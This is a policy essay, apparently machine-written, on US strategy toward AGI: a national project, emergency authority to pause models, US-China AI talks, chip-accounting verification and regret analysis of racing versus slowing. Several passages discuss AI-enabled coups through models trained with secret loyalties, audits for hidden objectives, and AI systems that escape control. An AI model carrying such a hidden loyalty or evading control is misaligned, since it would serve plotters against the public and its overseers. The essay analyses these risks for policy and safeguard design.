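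A national project has two advantages. The government can protect one site against a top-priority foreign operation far better than it can protect six companies. And a project with no domestic competitor can stop for a month to investigate a worrying result without losing customers.

The claim about cost is weaker now than when it was made. The original Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money. Companies spending $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure (a round figure for illustration) would spend as much in about a month. A government that wanted to lead would have to take over the companies' computers or pay for comparable ones.

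China might also treat the project as a bid for dominance. Two months after the memo, Eric Schmidt, who chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that such a project would invite sabotage. A single well-known site would be easier to target than many scattered ones.

Researchers might leave too. Many at American laboratories are foreign citizens, who usually can't get a security clearance, and some Americans would refuse secret military work. As an invented example, if 30% of a laboratory's staff could not get clearance and 20% of the rest declined to join, the project would start with 56% of the staff. Those who left would take their knowledge with them, possibly abroad. Secrecy also doesn't guarantee security. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the atomic bomb's design to the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos.

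### Fewer people who can refuse

The most serious objection is the risk of a coup at home. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group seize a state, even an established democracy. People who try to take power illegally have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse, and AI that does their jobs would remove that check.

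Suppose a plot needs ten senior officers, and each independently has a 70% chance of cooperating. The chance that all ten cooperate is about 3% (0.7¹⁰). If AI systems replace eight of them, the plotters need only two people, and the chance rises to 49%. The numbers are invented, and real officers influence each other, but the effect is large under almost any assumptions.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to that person instead of to the law. Someone with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty, which later models might inherit if AI helps build them. Or a few people could have sole use of unmatched capabilities in, for instance, strategy or hacking. A company's executives could try any of these, so leaving AGI in private hands doesn't remove the risk. A national project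 makes the third much easier, because it puts the best system in one place and gives a few officials control over access.

Their proposed safeguards include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, having outside experts check models for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest capabilities. Governments would also need rules for their own use of AI, including a requirement that military systems follow the law as well as orders. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June presidential memorandum covers part of this by requiring military AI to be robust, "steerable" and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. But a steerable system could help a commander who was plotting a coup, unless it also refused illegal orders.

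Such a refusal is risky because an AI that misjudges the law could disobey a legitimate order in battle. No one has yet shown that developers can reliably train a model to tell lawful orders from unlawful ones. Auditors can sometimes find a hidden aim. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of four teams uncovered a goal that researchers had trained into a model. But this result doesn't show that auditors would reliably find a loyalty that a skilled plotter had worked to conceal. Dividing access and recording every use depend less on unproven techniques, so those safeguards should come first.

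| Arrangement | Speed | Security | Safety | Accountability | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Immediate | Varies by company | Depends on the least careful company | To the company's board | None needed |
| Binding audits and reporting | Slow to enact | Can set a minimum | Same minimum for everyone | To a regulator and the courts | A new statute for most of it |
| Partnership | Weeks to months | Good, with government help | Strong for cyber, weaker elsewhere | Poor while the terms are secret | Executive order and contracts |
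| National project | Years | Potentially the best, at a single target | Can pause, but has few outside critics | To the president, and to Congress if informed | A new statute and a large budget |

### Who could act on a million programmers

Mitre's opening question to the Senate offers a good test case, in which a company tells officials that its next model can do the work of a million top programmers. What happens next depends on the arrangement between the government and the company. The duties shown for a binding law and a national project are hypothetical, since neither exists.

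| Arrangement | Who must hear of it | Who can act | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The board's committee | The company | Its own promise |
| Binding audits and reporting | A regulator, within 72 hours | The regulator, which can order tests or a short pause | The statute |
| Partnership | Nobody, though the company may tell the NSA | The NSA can designate the model, and the company decides on release | Order 14409 and the company's consent |
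| National project | The project's director, the president and congressional committees | The director and the president | The founding statute |

The United States is now between the first and third rows. If the company cooperates, the NSA can test the model for up to a month before trusted partners receive it, but the company can keep using it during that month. A million programmers working for 30 days would do 120,000 years of work, at 250 working days a year. If the company directs that effort at AI research, the model may no longer be its best by the time officials finish testing it.

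If the company doesn't cooperate, officials have to use laws written for other purposes. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' and collect information from industry. Export controls can stop a company from sending model weights abroad. Neither clearly lets anyone order a company to switch off a model in its own American data center. The president could try to seize the laboratory, but the model would be running while lawyers argued about emergency powers. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

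A short statute would close most of this gap. It would require companies to notify the government when an internal model passes a stated threshold, and let one named official order a pause of perhaps two weeks, subject to quick court review. The statute would impose little burden if AGI never arrived. It would also avoid the main dangers of a national project, because the official could stop a model but not use it.

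### The Super Intelligence Force and the new Congress

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton. Its vice chairs come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, reports that the Force will rely mainly on industry to manage risk. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, or until about February 1, 2027, if the count began with the announcement. It will also review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities".

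That last phrase matters because the million-programmer case depends on authority that doesn't clearly exist. Clayton has also said that "the risk of not being first is high", so the person judging whether to slow a company down has the job of keeping the country ahead. Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* reports that Trump has rejected calls for new regulation, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the laboratories to accept responsibility themselves.

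Congress has told the Pentagon to plan for advanced AI, explicitly including AGI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the law, which required the secretary to set up a committee by April 1, 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast how the technology will develop, assess what adversaries are doing, and work out how people can override AI systems. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, with the unclassified part open to the public. That report will be the first real evidence of whether the department has taken the task seriously. The committee has no power over companies, and its mandate expires at the end of 2027.

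The midterm elections on November 3 changed who will read these reports. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* gave early counts of at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats for the Democrats, with some races undecided. The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force two days after the vote, but the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* dates the founding memorandum to October 13, before the election. The task force will coordinate prosecutions of people who misuse AI and advise on proposals that avoid "burdensome regulation".

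Federal authority over the laboratories has therefore not changed since the election. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects the new majorities to investigate the technology companies after they take office in January. Committees with subpoena power could demand the confidential testing framework and the audits promised in the accord. Passing a binding law is harder because it may require overriding a veto, which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Based on early counts, Democrats would need up to 13 Republican senators and 38 Republican representatives. A better route may be the annual defense act, which presidents rarely veto. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

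## Negotiating limits with China and checking compliance

A law passed by Congress does not bind laboratories in China. If American companies have to pause when a model looks dangerous and Chinese companies don't, the United States gives up part of its lead and may still face the same danger a few months later. An agreement with Beijing could fix this, but only if the two governments want some of the same things and each can tell whether the other is cheating.

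### Shared and opposed interests

In August 2025, Michael Chase and William Marcellino of RAND used the five problems to examine how AGI would affect relations between the United States and China. They think AGI could raise the risk of conflict, but that at least some cooperation would probably help both sides avoid outcomes neither wants. They don't expect the two countries to cooperate without deliberate diplomacy.

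The clearest shared interest is in stopping non-experts from building weapons of mass destruction, because borders would not stop a pandemic. Even so, the remedies would affect the two sides unequally. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, so a ban on releasing dangerous weights would hurt them more. Neither government gains from an AI system that nobody can stop, but a government that explains how a system escaped also reveals to its rival what the system can do.

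The United States and China have mostly opposed interests on decisive weapons, since each would like to have one and deny it to the other. Their interests overlap narrowly, because both would be in danger if AI compromised any country's nuclear command system. Systemic shifts in power offer even less to negotiate about. Beijing seems very unlikely to agree to use less AI in its factories so that the American navy can keep its advantage. On instability, both want to avoid a war, but the side that is ahead also gains leverage from its rival's fear.

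Officials seem to have sorted the problems in much the same way. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested talks on uncontrollable AI agents and on keeping cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state actors. A shared fear of accidents does not mean that both countries want to slow down, and a mathematical model of the race from RAND suggests that incentives will continue to favor acceleration.

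The two countries' interests will also change as the technology advances. CNAS (2026) divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it, and both have it. Limits are probably easiest to negotiate in the first phase, when neither government knows which side they will hurt more. A state about to achieve AGI has much more to give up, and its rival has more reason to suspect a trick.

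### What is known of Beijing's aims

In April 2023, the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, a much less ambitious goal. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a clearer goal, which is to have AI devices and agents in use across more than 70% of their potential market by 2027. This is a goal for adoption and could be met without AGI. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, for example, has said his company's goal is AGI.

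Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, where China would have more support than in any smaller group that Washington organized. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, listed three subjects for the November talks: a common definition of major risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a framework that gives more countries a say.

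China also has reasons to talk that have little to do with AI safety. Talks about AI help keep relations with Washington calm even if they produce no agreement. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* says Xi Jinping wants stable relations with Washington before a party leadership congress in 2027. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls".

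All this is compatible with a government that mainly wants to spread existing AI and catch up cheaply, but a government with a secret AGI program would make the same speeches. Evidence about where China's scarce chips go would be more informative than anything its diplomats say.

### The dead zone of arms control

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed a chapter to the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Agreements on nuclear technology, by contrast, are possible because enriching uranium takes specialized plants that do little else. Inspectors can measure whether the uranium is enriched to the few percent that a power station needs or the roughly 90% typical of a bomb, without learning much about the rest of the country's economy or armed forces.

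Limits on AI are hard to verify because its civilian and military uses look alike from a distance, and because companies and armies use the same technology almost everywhere. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket can also plan them for an invasion fleet, so an inspector would have to look closely at what the model is doing. Inspectors would need this access to almost all the places that use AI, and would see trade secrets and war plans along the way. A state may reasonably fear that kind of inspection more than it fears a rival's cheating.

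Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military uses of AI recognizable rather than restricting AI itself. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on standards such as verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols for military systems. Members would enforce the standards on each other and use their market power against outsiders. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products and help cover compliance costs, while companies that stayed out could lose access to valuable markets.

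The scheme would work best for equipment that both sides can observe, such as drones. It would work much less well against deliberate concealment, because a commander could leave the watermark off a military system and run it on ordinary chips. A mark that identifies military systems to inspectors may also help an enemy choose which ones to attack. In a cartel, each member can also gain by secretly breaking the rules while the others keep them, and the members could use safety standards to shut out smaller competitors.

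The proposal's largest gap is that it doesn't limit AGI development. A company could build an automated AI researcher as a civilian product, comply with every rule about military markings, and still cause the fear that drives the race.

### How many chips can go missing

An agreement to limit development would need something to measure. Chips are the best candidate because they are physical objects and few factories can make advanced ones. In principle, each chip could be registered when it leaves the factory, and its owner would report its location from then on. Inspectors would visit a sample of the reported sites and check the chips' serial numbers against the register.

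An illustrative calculation shows how complete the register has to be. Suppose a country has one million AI chips and inspectors can account for 930,000. Each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, and a training run makes use of 40% of that. The 70,000 missing chips together provide:

70,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a frontier model released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The missing chips would take about 207 days to do that much computation.

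The last column of the table assumes that better training methods have cut the compute needed for the same result by two-thirds.

| Chips accounted for | Chips missing | Time to match Grok 4's training | Time with better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 70,000 | 207 days | 69 days |
| 96% | 40,000 | 1 year | 4 months |
| 99% | 10,000 | 4 years | 16 months |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 40 years | 13 years |

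If inspectors accounted for 93% of the chips, a secret training run of this size could start and finish between two yearly inspections. To make the run take at least a year, they would have to account for about 96% of the chips today and nearly 99% after the improvement in methods. The required percentage also rises as the country buys more chips. If it had ten million, a 99% count would leave 100,000 missing, which is worse than the original case. A treaty should therefore set a maximum number of missing chips and lower it over time.

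Real gaps may be at least this large. Before Washington tightened its rules in November 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get 7% of its advanced computing power from smuggled chips and nearly a third from renting data centers abroad, The Straits Times reported. Smugglers are unlikely to register their chips. A count limited to American and Chinese territory would also miss the data centers abroad, so the countries that host them would have to take part.

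Ordinary chip failures also make compliance harder to check. If 5% of a million chips failed each year (a hypothetical rate), 50,000 would legitimately drop out of use. Unless owners had to hand in the failed chips, a government could report working chips as broken and build up a secret stock.

The calculation overstates the danger of a large training run, because the missing chips are useful for one only if someone connects them. Including cooling, 70,000 of these chips would draw roughly 100 megawatts, and a site that size is hard to hide. Spreading them over ten small sites would hide them better but slow the training. However, the calculation understates the danger from a country that has stolen a model's weights, because that country could skip the training and use all 70,000 chips to run copies.

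### Seeing inside data centers and chips

Satellites can find large data centers from their construction, power lines and cooling equipment. Inspectors can count the machines and look at the cables between them, since training a large model usually needs faster connections than answering customers' questions does. But neither method can show what the chips are computing. Inspections would also give a rival information useful for sabotage, which makes them harder to accept for any state worried about that threat.

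Hardware that records its own use could fill this gap. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the model weights they hold in memory. The owner would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check whether the snapshots from a sample of chips matched those records. If 1% of registered chips held snapshots from a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 0.1% did, the sample would have to be about 3,000 to give the same chance. Sampling can therefore keep inspections of registered chips fairly small, but it can't detect the use of unregistered chips.

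The chip's owner has physical control of it and can try to tamper with it, so the logging has to work even when a state's engineers attack it. Both governments also have to trust the chip's designer. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips, and Washington would be at least as suspicious of logs from a Huawei chip. Engineers from both countries might have to design or test the recording device together. The device would also have to prove that a run obeyed the rules without revealing the model's weights. Parts of this are technically plausible, but no government has relied on such a system for a treaty.

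Rules about human control of weapons would be even harder to check. An army can change its software within minutes of the inspectors leaving. A person can also be present without controlling anything. An officer who approves 600 targets an hour has an average of six seconds for each, and a rule would have to be very detailed to settle whether that counts as human control.

### How the leader could show restraint

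Verification helps a government learn whether another has broken an agreement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that China might attack even if the United States means no harm, because China can't be sure of that. The paper defines restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI would make it easy to do so, and discusses two ways to make such a decision believable.

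A state can send a costly signal by setting up a penalty for its own aggression or by accepting a burden that an aggressive state would rather avoid. The simplest costly signal is a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, a method known as tying hands. Foreclosure guarantees go further by making it very hard or impossible for the United States to attack in a particular way, even if its leaders wanted to.

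Patell and Guest give two reasons why signals that work in ordinary diplomacy may fail in negotiations over AGI. First, AGI could make the gains from aggression far larger than what a government loses by breaking a promise. To use invented numbers, if breaking a promise lost a government 50 units of reputation and dominance were worth 1,000, an aggressive government would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it. Second, leaders may be replaced, or power may change them. A Chinese official could believe everything the current president says and still worry about the next one.

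Nearer-term options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and changing who in government may use the most powerful systems. Hardware that keeps an AI from having certain capabilities would be more convincing than these, provided China could check it, which again raises the problem of inspection.

Restraint looks more practical when the rival is uncertain about several things. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 70% chance that AI can bring dominance, a 70% chance that the United States is on the way to it, and an 80% chance that Washington would abuse it. Multiplied together, these give a combined probability of 39%, above the one-in-three level at which attacking looked worthwhile in the earlier example. If American restraint lowers the last figure from 80% to 60%, the combined probability falls to 29%, below that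 level. But if Chinese leaders are already certain that AI can bring dominance and that the United States will achieve it, the same restraint only lowers the combined probability from 80% to 60%, and an attack still looks worthwhile. The United States should therefore start showing restraint early, while Chinese leaders still have doubts on those two points.

An agreement with China would also have to cover AI companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat human players at Go, as an extension of American state power. A pledge from the Pentagon might mean little to them if the most capable system belonged to a company that had made no pledge itself.

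Patell and Guest argue that the United States would adopt these measures for its own benefit, to make a very damaging war less likely, though critics may see them as a concession to an adversary. They add that the United States sometimes built its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. Their argument is persuasive as long as the measures give up only the ability to destroy China's government or its deterrent. Weakening the defense of Taiwan would be a different kind of reassurance and would sacrifice much more.

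### The talks of 2026

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* recounts that Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The May summit introduced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and in November the two sides were still promising to write an action plan for it.

The concrete steps on AI came in September, when American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side, and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Including AI in the trade talks quickly gave it senior attention, but a dispute over tariffs could also interrupt talks about runaway agents.

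At the summit that followed, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-US AI Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting was due by November.

The channel is for cases like the July attack on Hugging Face. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to know quickly whether anyone had ordered it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks what counts as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first need a system that makes its own companies report serious incidents.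 The United States has no such general federal requirement, so an American official might know less about an incident than the Chinese official asking about it.

After the Shenzhen summit on November 19, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. The Chinese version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says only that AI should remain under human control, which could refer to chatbots as well as weapons.

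President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The newer understanding covers far more operations, but neither side has defined "major", and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

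It is unclear whether the dialogue due by November took place. On November 21, United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed it for November 27. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposed that they also discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

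### Possible agreements, from easiest to hardest

A useful way to rank agreements is to ask how much cheating each could tolerate. Let B be what the United States gains if China complies and L what it loses if China cheats unnoticed. By the same expected-value reasoning as for an attack with a decisive weapon, the agreement is worth signing if the chance of such cheating is less than B / (B + L). For an incident channel, B might be 10 and L only 1, so the channel is worth having unless the chance of cheating exceeds 91%. For a cap on training, B might be 50 and L 200, and the chance would have to be below 20%. These values are invented, but the order they suggest is fairly robust:

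1. **Incident notices.** Each side can ignore a message it doesn't believe, and sending a false one costs the sender credibility.
2. **Common safety tests and screening of DNA orders.** Both countries benefit even if only one of them acts, although the most dangerous test questions would have to stay secret.
3. **Human control of nuclear weapons, and no AI attacks on nuclear command systems.** Inspectors could hardly check either promise, but each government has strong reasons of its own to keep the first.
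4. **Declaration of large data centers and training runs.** Satellites could check the sites, and visits could check some of the rest.
5. **Recognizable military AI.** This needs common technical standards and the cooperation of rival companies.
6. **A cap on training, or a ban on fully automated AI research.** It would require nearly complete chip accounting as well as a way to see what registered chips are doing.

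Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. If they are right, only the first two or three items are realistic in the next few years. A short timeline to AGI would make the last item more valuable, but it wouldn't make the chip register any easier to build.

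### Would an agreement bind only the United States?

Skeptics fear that the United States would keep its promises and China would not. American companies have employees who talk to reporters and shareholders who sue, and Congress can demand their documents. A secret program in China would face fewer of these risks of exposure. The best precedent for this fear is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspection system. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, while the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its program.

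Skeptics can also point to China's recent trade record. China is on course to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has delivered only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in the same article, says Beijing's goal was to drag things out and keep talking. A cap set at today's frontier would also end the American lead, because it would stop American companies immediately and Chinese companies perhaps seven months later.

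China's Commerce Ministry has made a similar complaint, saying that November's US chip rules violated understandings between the two presidents. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so Chinese negotiators may doubt that Washington would accept any binding limit.

The United States should not sign a cap on training without inspection, because the skeptics' case against one is strong. Their case against an incident channel is weak, since it doesn't require either country to give up any capability. For the agreements in between, negotiators can reduce the risk by moving in stages. For example, both countries could first declare their largest data centers, then allow visits, and accept limits on training only after several years of accurate chip counts. Either side could stop at any stage, and the United States would have learned about China's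 program even if the two countries never agreed to limit training.

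## Choosing a strategy when the five problems pull against each other

The United States could negotiate limits on AGI, race to build it first, deny rivals the means to build it, deter them with threats, make itself more resilient, or seek a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence. Each strategy helps with at least one of Mitre's five problems, but most make another worse.

| Strategy | Decisive weapons | Shifts in power | Non-experts and weapons of mass destruction | Loss of control | Instability |
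|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to be first | Helps if a short lead is decisive | Helps a little, since adoption matters more than invention | Harms: less time for safeguards | Harms: less time for testing | Harms: rivals fear domination |
| Deny rivals the means | Helps: slows their programs | Helps until they make their own chips | Helps a little: fewer stolen weights in circulation | Does nothing unless developers use the time for safety | Harms: looks like a bid for dominance |
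| Deter by threat | Helps if states can recognize a bid for dominance | Does nothing: ordinary AI still spreads | Does nothing: a small group has no AI project to threaten | Helps: discourages the riskiest projects | Harms: sabotage can escalate |
| Build resilience | Helps: a rival's breakthrough does less damage | Helps: fewer disasters interrupt adoption | Helps: vaccines work whoever the attacker is | Helps with limited incidents | Helps: an attack achieves less |
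| Slow development by agreement | Helps if both sides comply | Harms the leader, whose lead may shrink | Helps: defenders get more time | Helps: developers get more time for testing | Helps if inspectors can check |
| Prohibit superintelligence | Helps if everyone complies | Does nothing: weaker AI still spreads | Does nothing: weaker models can already assist | Helps most | Helps if inspectors can check, harms if they can't |

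Some of these entries are disputed. Sarah Kreps, for example, thinks a faster approach to AGI would reduce instability. Counting the entries would also be a mistake, because they don't carry equal weight. Resilience helps in every column, but backup power and vaccines would do little against a superintelligence that had escaped control. The case for racing depends mostly on the first column, which could matter more than all the others or not at all.

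A government can combine some of the strategies, such as chip controls and resilience, but it can't both race at full speed and slow down by agreement. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that any strategy must preserve people's meaningful agency alongside AI and keep relations between rivals stable enough to make that possible. A plan that sacrifices one of these to protect the other would therefore fail.

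### The beliefs behind each choice

People who favor different strategies often want the same things for the country but disagree about what AI will do. Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine with two others. Followers of the extinction doctrine agree with followers of the dominance doctrine about how powerful AI will become and how soon, but they think people will lose control of it, which would probably lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Followers of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of human work, but they don't expect it to let one state prevail over all the others or to end civilization.

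Racing for supremacy makes sense only if superintelligence would let its owner overpower every rival and the owner could control it. Someone who doubts it would be that powerful should care more about adoption of AI than about a lead of a few months. If the doubt is about control, an American superintelligence should be nearly as frightening as a Chinese one, and the doubter will tend to favor prohibition or a long slowdown. Threats against AI projects fit both the dominance and the extinction doctrines, because a rival's project is dangerous whether or not the rival can control the result.

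People who favor denial also tend to expect more from AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) interviewed dozens of people about American AI exports and found that strict control appealed especially to security officials and analysts who forecast dramatic advances soon. Those who wanted to spread American systems abroad took the opposite view of the risks and benefits.

Another argument for racing does not depend on AGI providing a decisive weapon. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* argues that countries that fall behind in AI will depend on foreign technology and be vulnerable to coercion. That is plausible, but it supports seeking a lasting lead in building and using AI more than it supports a sprint to AGI. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* calls the contest a "diffusion marathon" for this reason.

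RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) starts from national goals and sets out six archetypal strategies. The table follows a ChatGPT-written summary of that report, Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, so its wording only approximates RAND's.

| Archetype | Belief behind it |
|---|---|
| Preserve responsible American leadership in AI technology | Every other strategy weakens without it |
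| Speed up adoption at home | Nations gain more from using inventions than from making them |
| Make the United States the hub of global AI networks | The supplier of chips and cloud services shapes standards and values |
| Ensure safety and alignment at home | AI could cause a catastrophe, and trusted models spread further |
| Maximize benefits for Americans | A country that loses public trust will lose power abroad |
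| Maximize benefits for the world | Countries that share the gains are more likely to cooperate |

The first archetype suits the dominance doctrine but doesn't require it. Adoption and benefits for Americans suit the replacement doctrine. Only the fourth archetype deals directly with loss of control, and one of its listed risks is that other countries will ignore American rules. None of the six is mainly about threatening rivals or prohibiting superintelligence, so an official who considers only these archetypes will miss part of the debate.

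An official can expose such beliefs by testing a strategy against several possible futures. In a Foreign Affairs essay, reposted by Kritik Bakış as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman use three questions to define eight possible worlds. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, they advise choosing one world as a base case and then checking how the strategy would do in more dangerous ones.

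### Regret, and how to make it favor racing

Officials who can't agree on probabilities can compare regrets. A strategy's regret in a given future is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff any strategy could achieve in that future. Under the minimax regret rule, officials choose the strategy whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest. In this example, the payoffs are invented, and hedging means continuing to develop AI while paying for security, resilience and the ability to slow down.

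| Strategy | Decisive first-mover advantage | Gradual spread | Loss of control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 80 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| Hedging | 55 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Slowing | 20 | 55 | 70 | 60 |

Racing falls furthest behind under loss of control, where it scores 70 lower than slowing. Slowing falls furthest behind if the first mover wins everything, where it scores 60 lower than racing. Hedging never scores more than 30 below the best strategy, so it is the best choice for limiting the worst-case shortfall.

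Now suppose the prize for winning the race is lasting world supremacy, so that racing's first payoff rises to 150. The largest regrets become 70 for racing, 95 for hedging and 130 for slowing, which makes racing the best choice. Racing takes the lead once that payoff passes 125. An advocate can therefore change the recommended strategy by describing a bigger prize, without showing that a decisive advantage is any more likely.

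Assigning probabilities to the three futures could reverse the result. If their chances are 10%, 60% and 30%, racing's average payoff is 45 even with the larger prize, against 53.5 for hedging and 56 for slowing. The payoff of 150 also assumes that the United States wins. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win a race and that the winner might not be the United States. With a 30% chance of losing and a payoff of −50 for a loss, racing's average payoff in the first future would fall to 90, and hedging would again rank first if its own payoff stayed the same.

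Even options that aren't chosen can change the result. Adding a prohibition with payoffs of 0, 30 and 120 to the original table makes the largest regrets 120 for racing, 80 for hedging, 60 for slowing and 80 for prohibition. Slowing now becomes the choice because its largest regret is the smallest.

A single payoff also doesn't show whose gains and losses it counts. RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* borrows a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Nagel between reasons that apply to everyone, such as the badness of suffering, and reasons that come from a person's own role. A president has special duties to Americans, but people everywhere would suffer from a loss of control. Counting only American losses would make racing look better than counting everyone's. Nagel thinks practical reasoning can't remove the tension between the two kinds of reasons.

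The table also leaves out how the choice of strategy affects the likelihood of each future. Racing may make loss of control more likely and may lead China to race too. The fifth problem is missing as well, because none of the three futures is a war caused by the race. The calculation can still help two people find the number they disagree about. Here they should argue about whether the prize is worth more than 125 and how likely anyone is to win it.

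### The slowdown debate of 2026

In late July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. The letter had 1,134 signers at its launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* later put the count at 1,224.

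The signers said that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates the view with payoffs of 3 each if neither side races, 2 each if both race, and, if only one races, 4 for that side and 0 for its rival.

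Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote the paper, think this picture understates the dangers of racing. Suppose any race creates a risk of catastrophe that lowers each side's payoff by 1.5 (an invented figure). A lone racer then gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither side has a reason to start. But if one side races anyway, the other gets 0.5 by racing too and −1.5 by holding back. Each side's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do, so reliable information about the rival is far more valuable than in the prisoner's dilemma.

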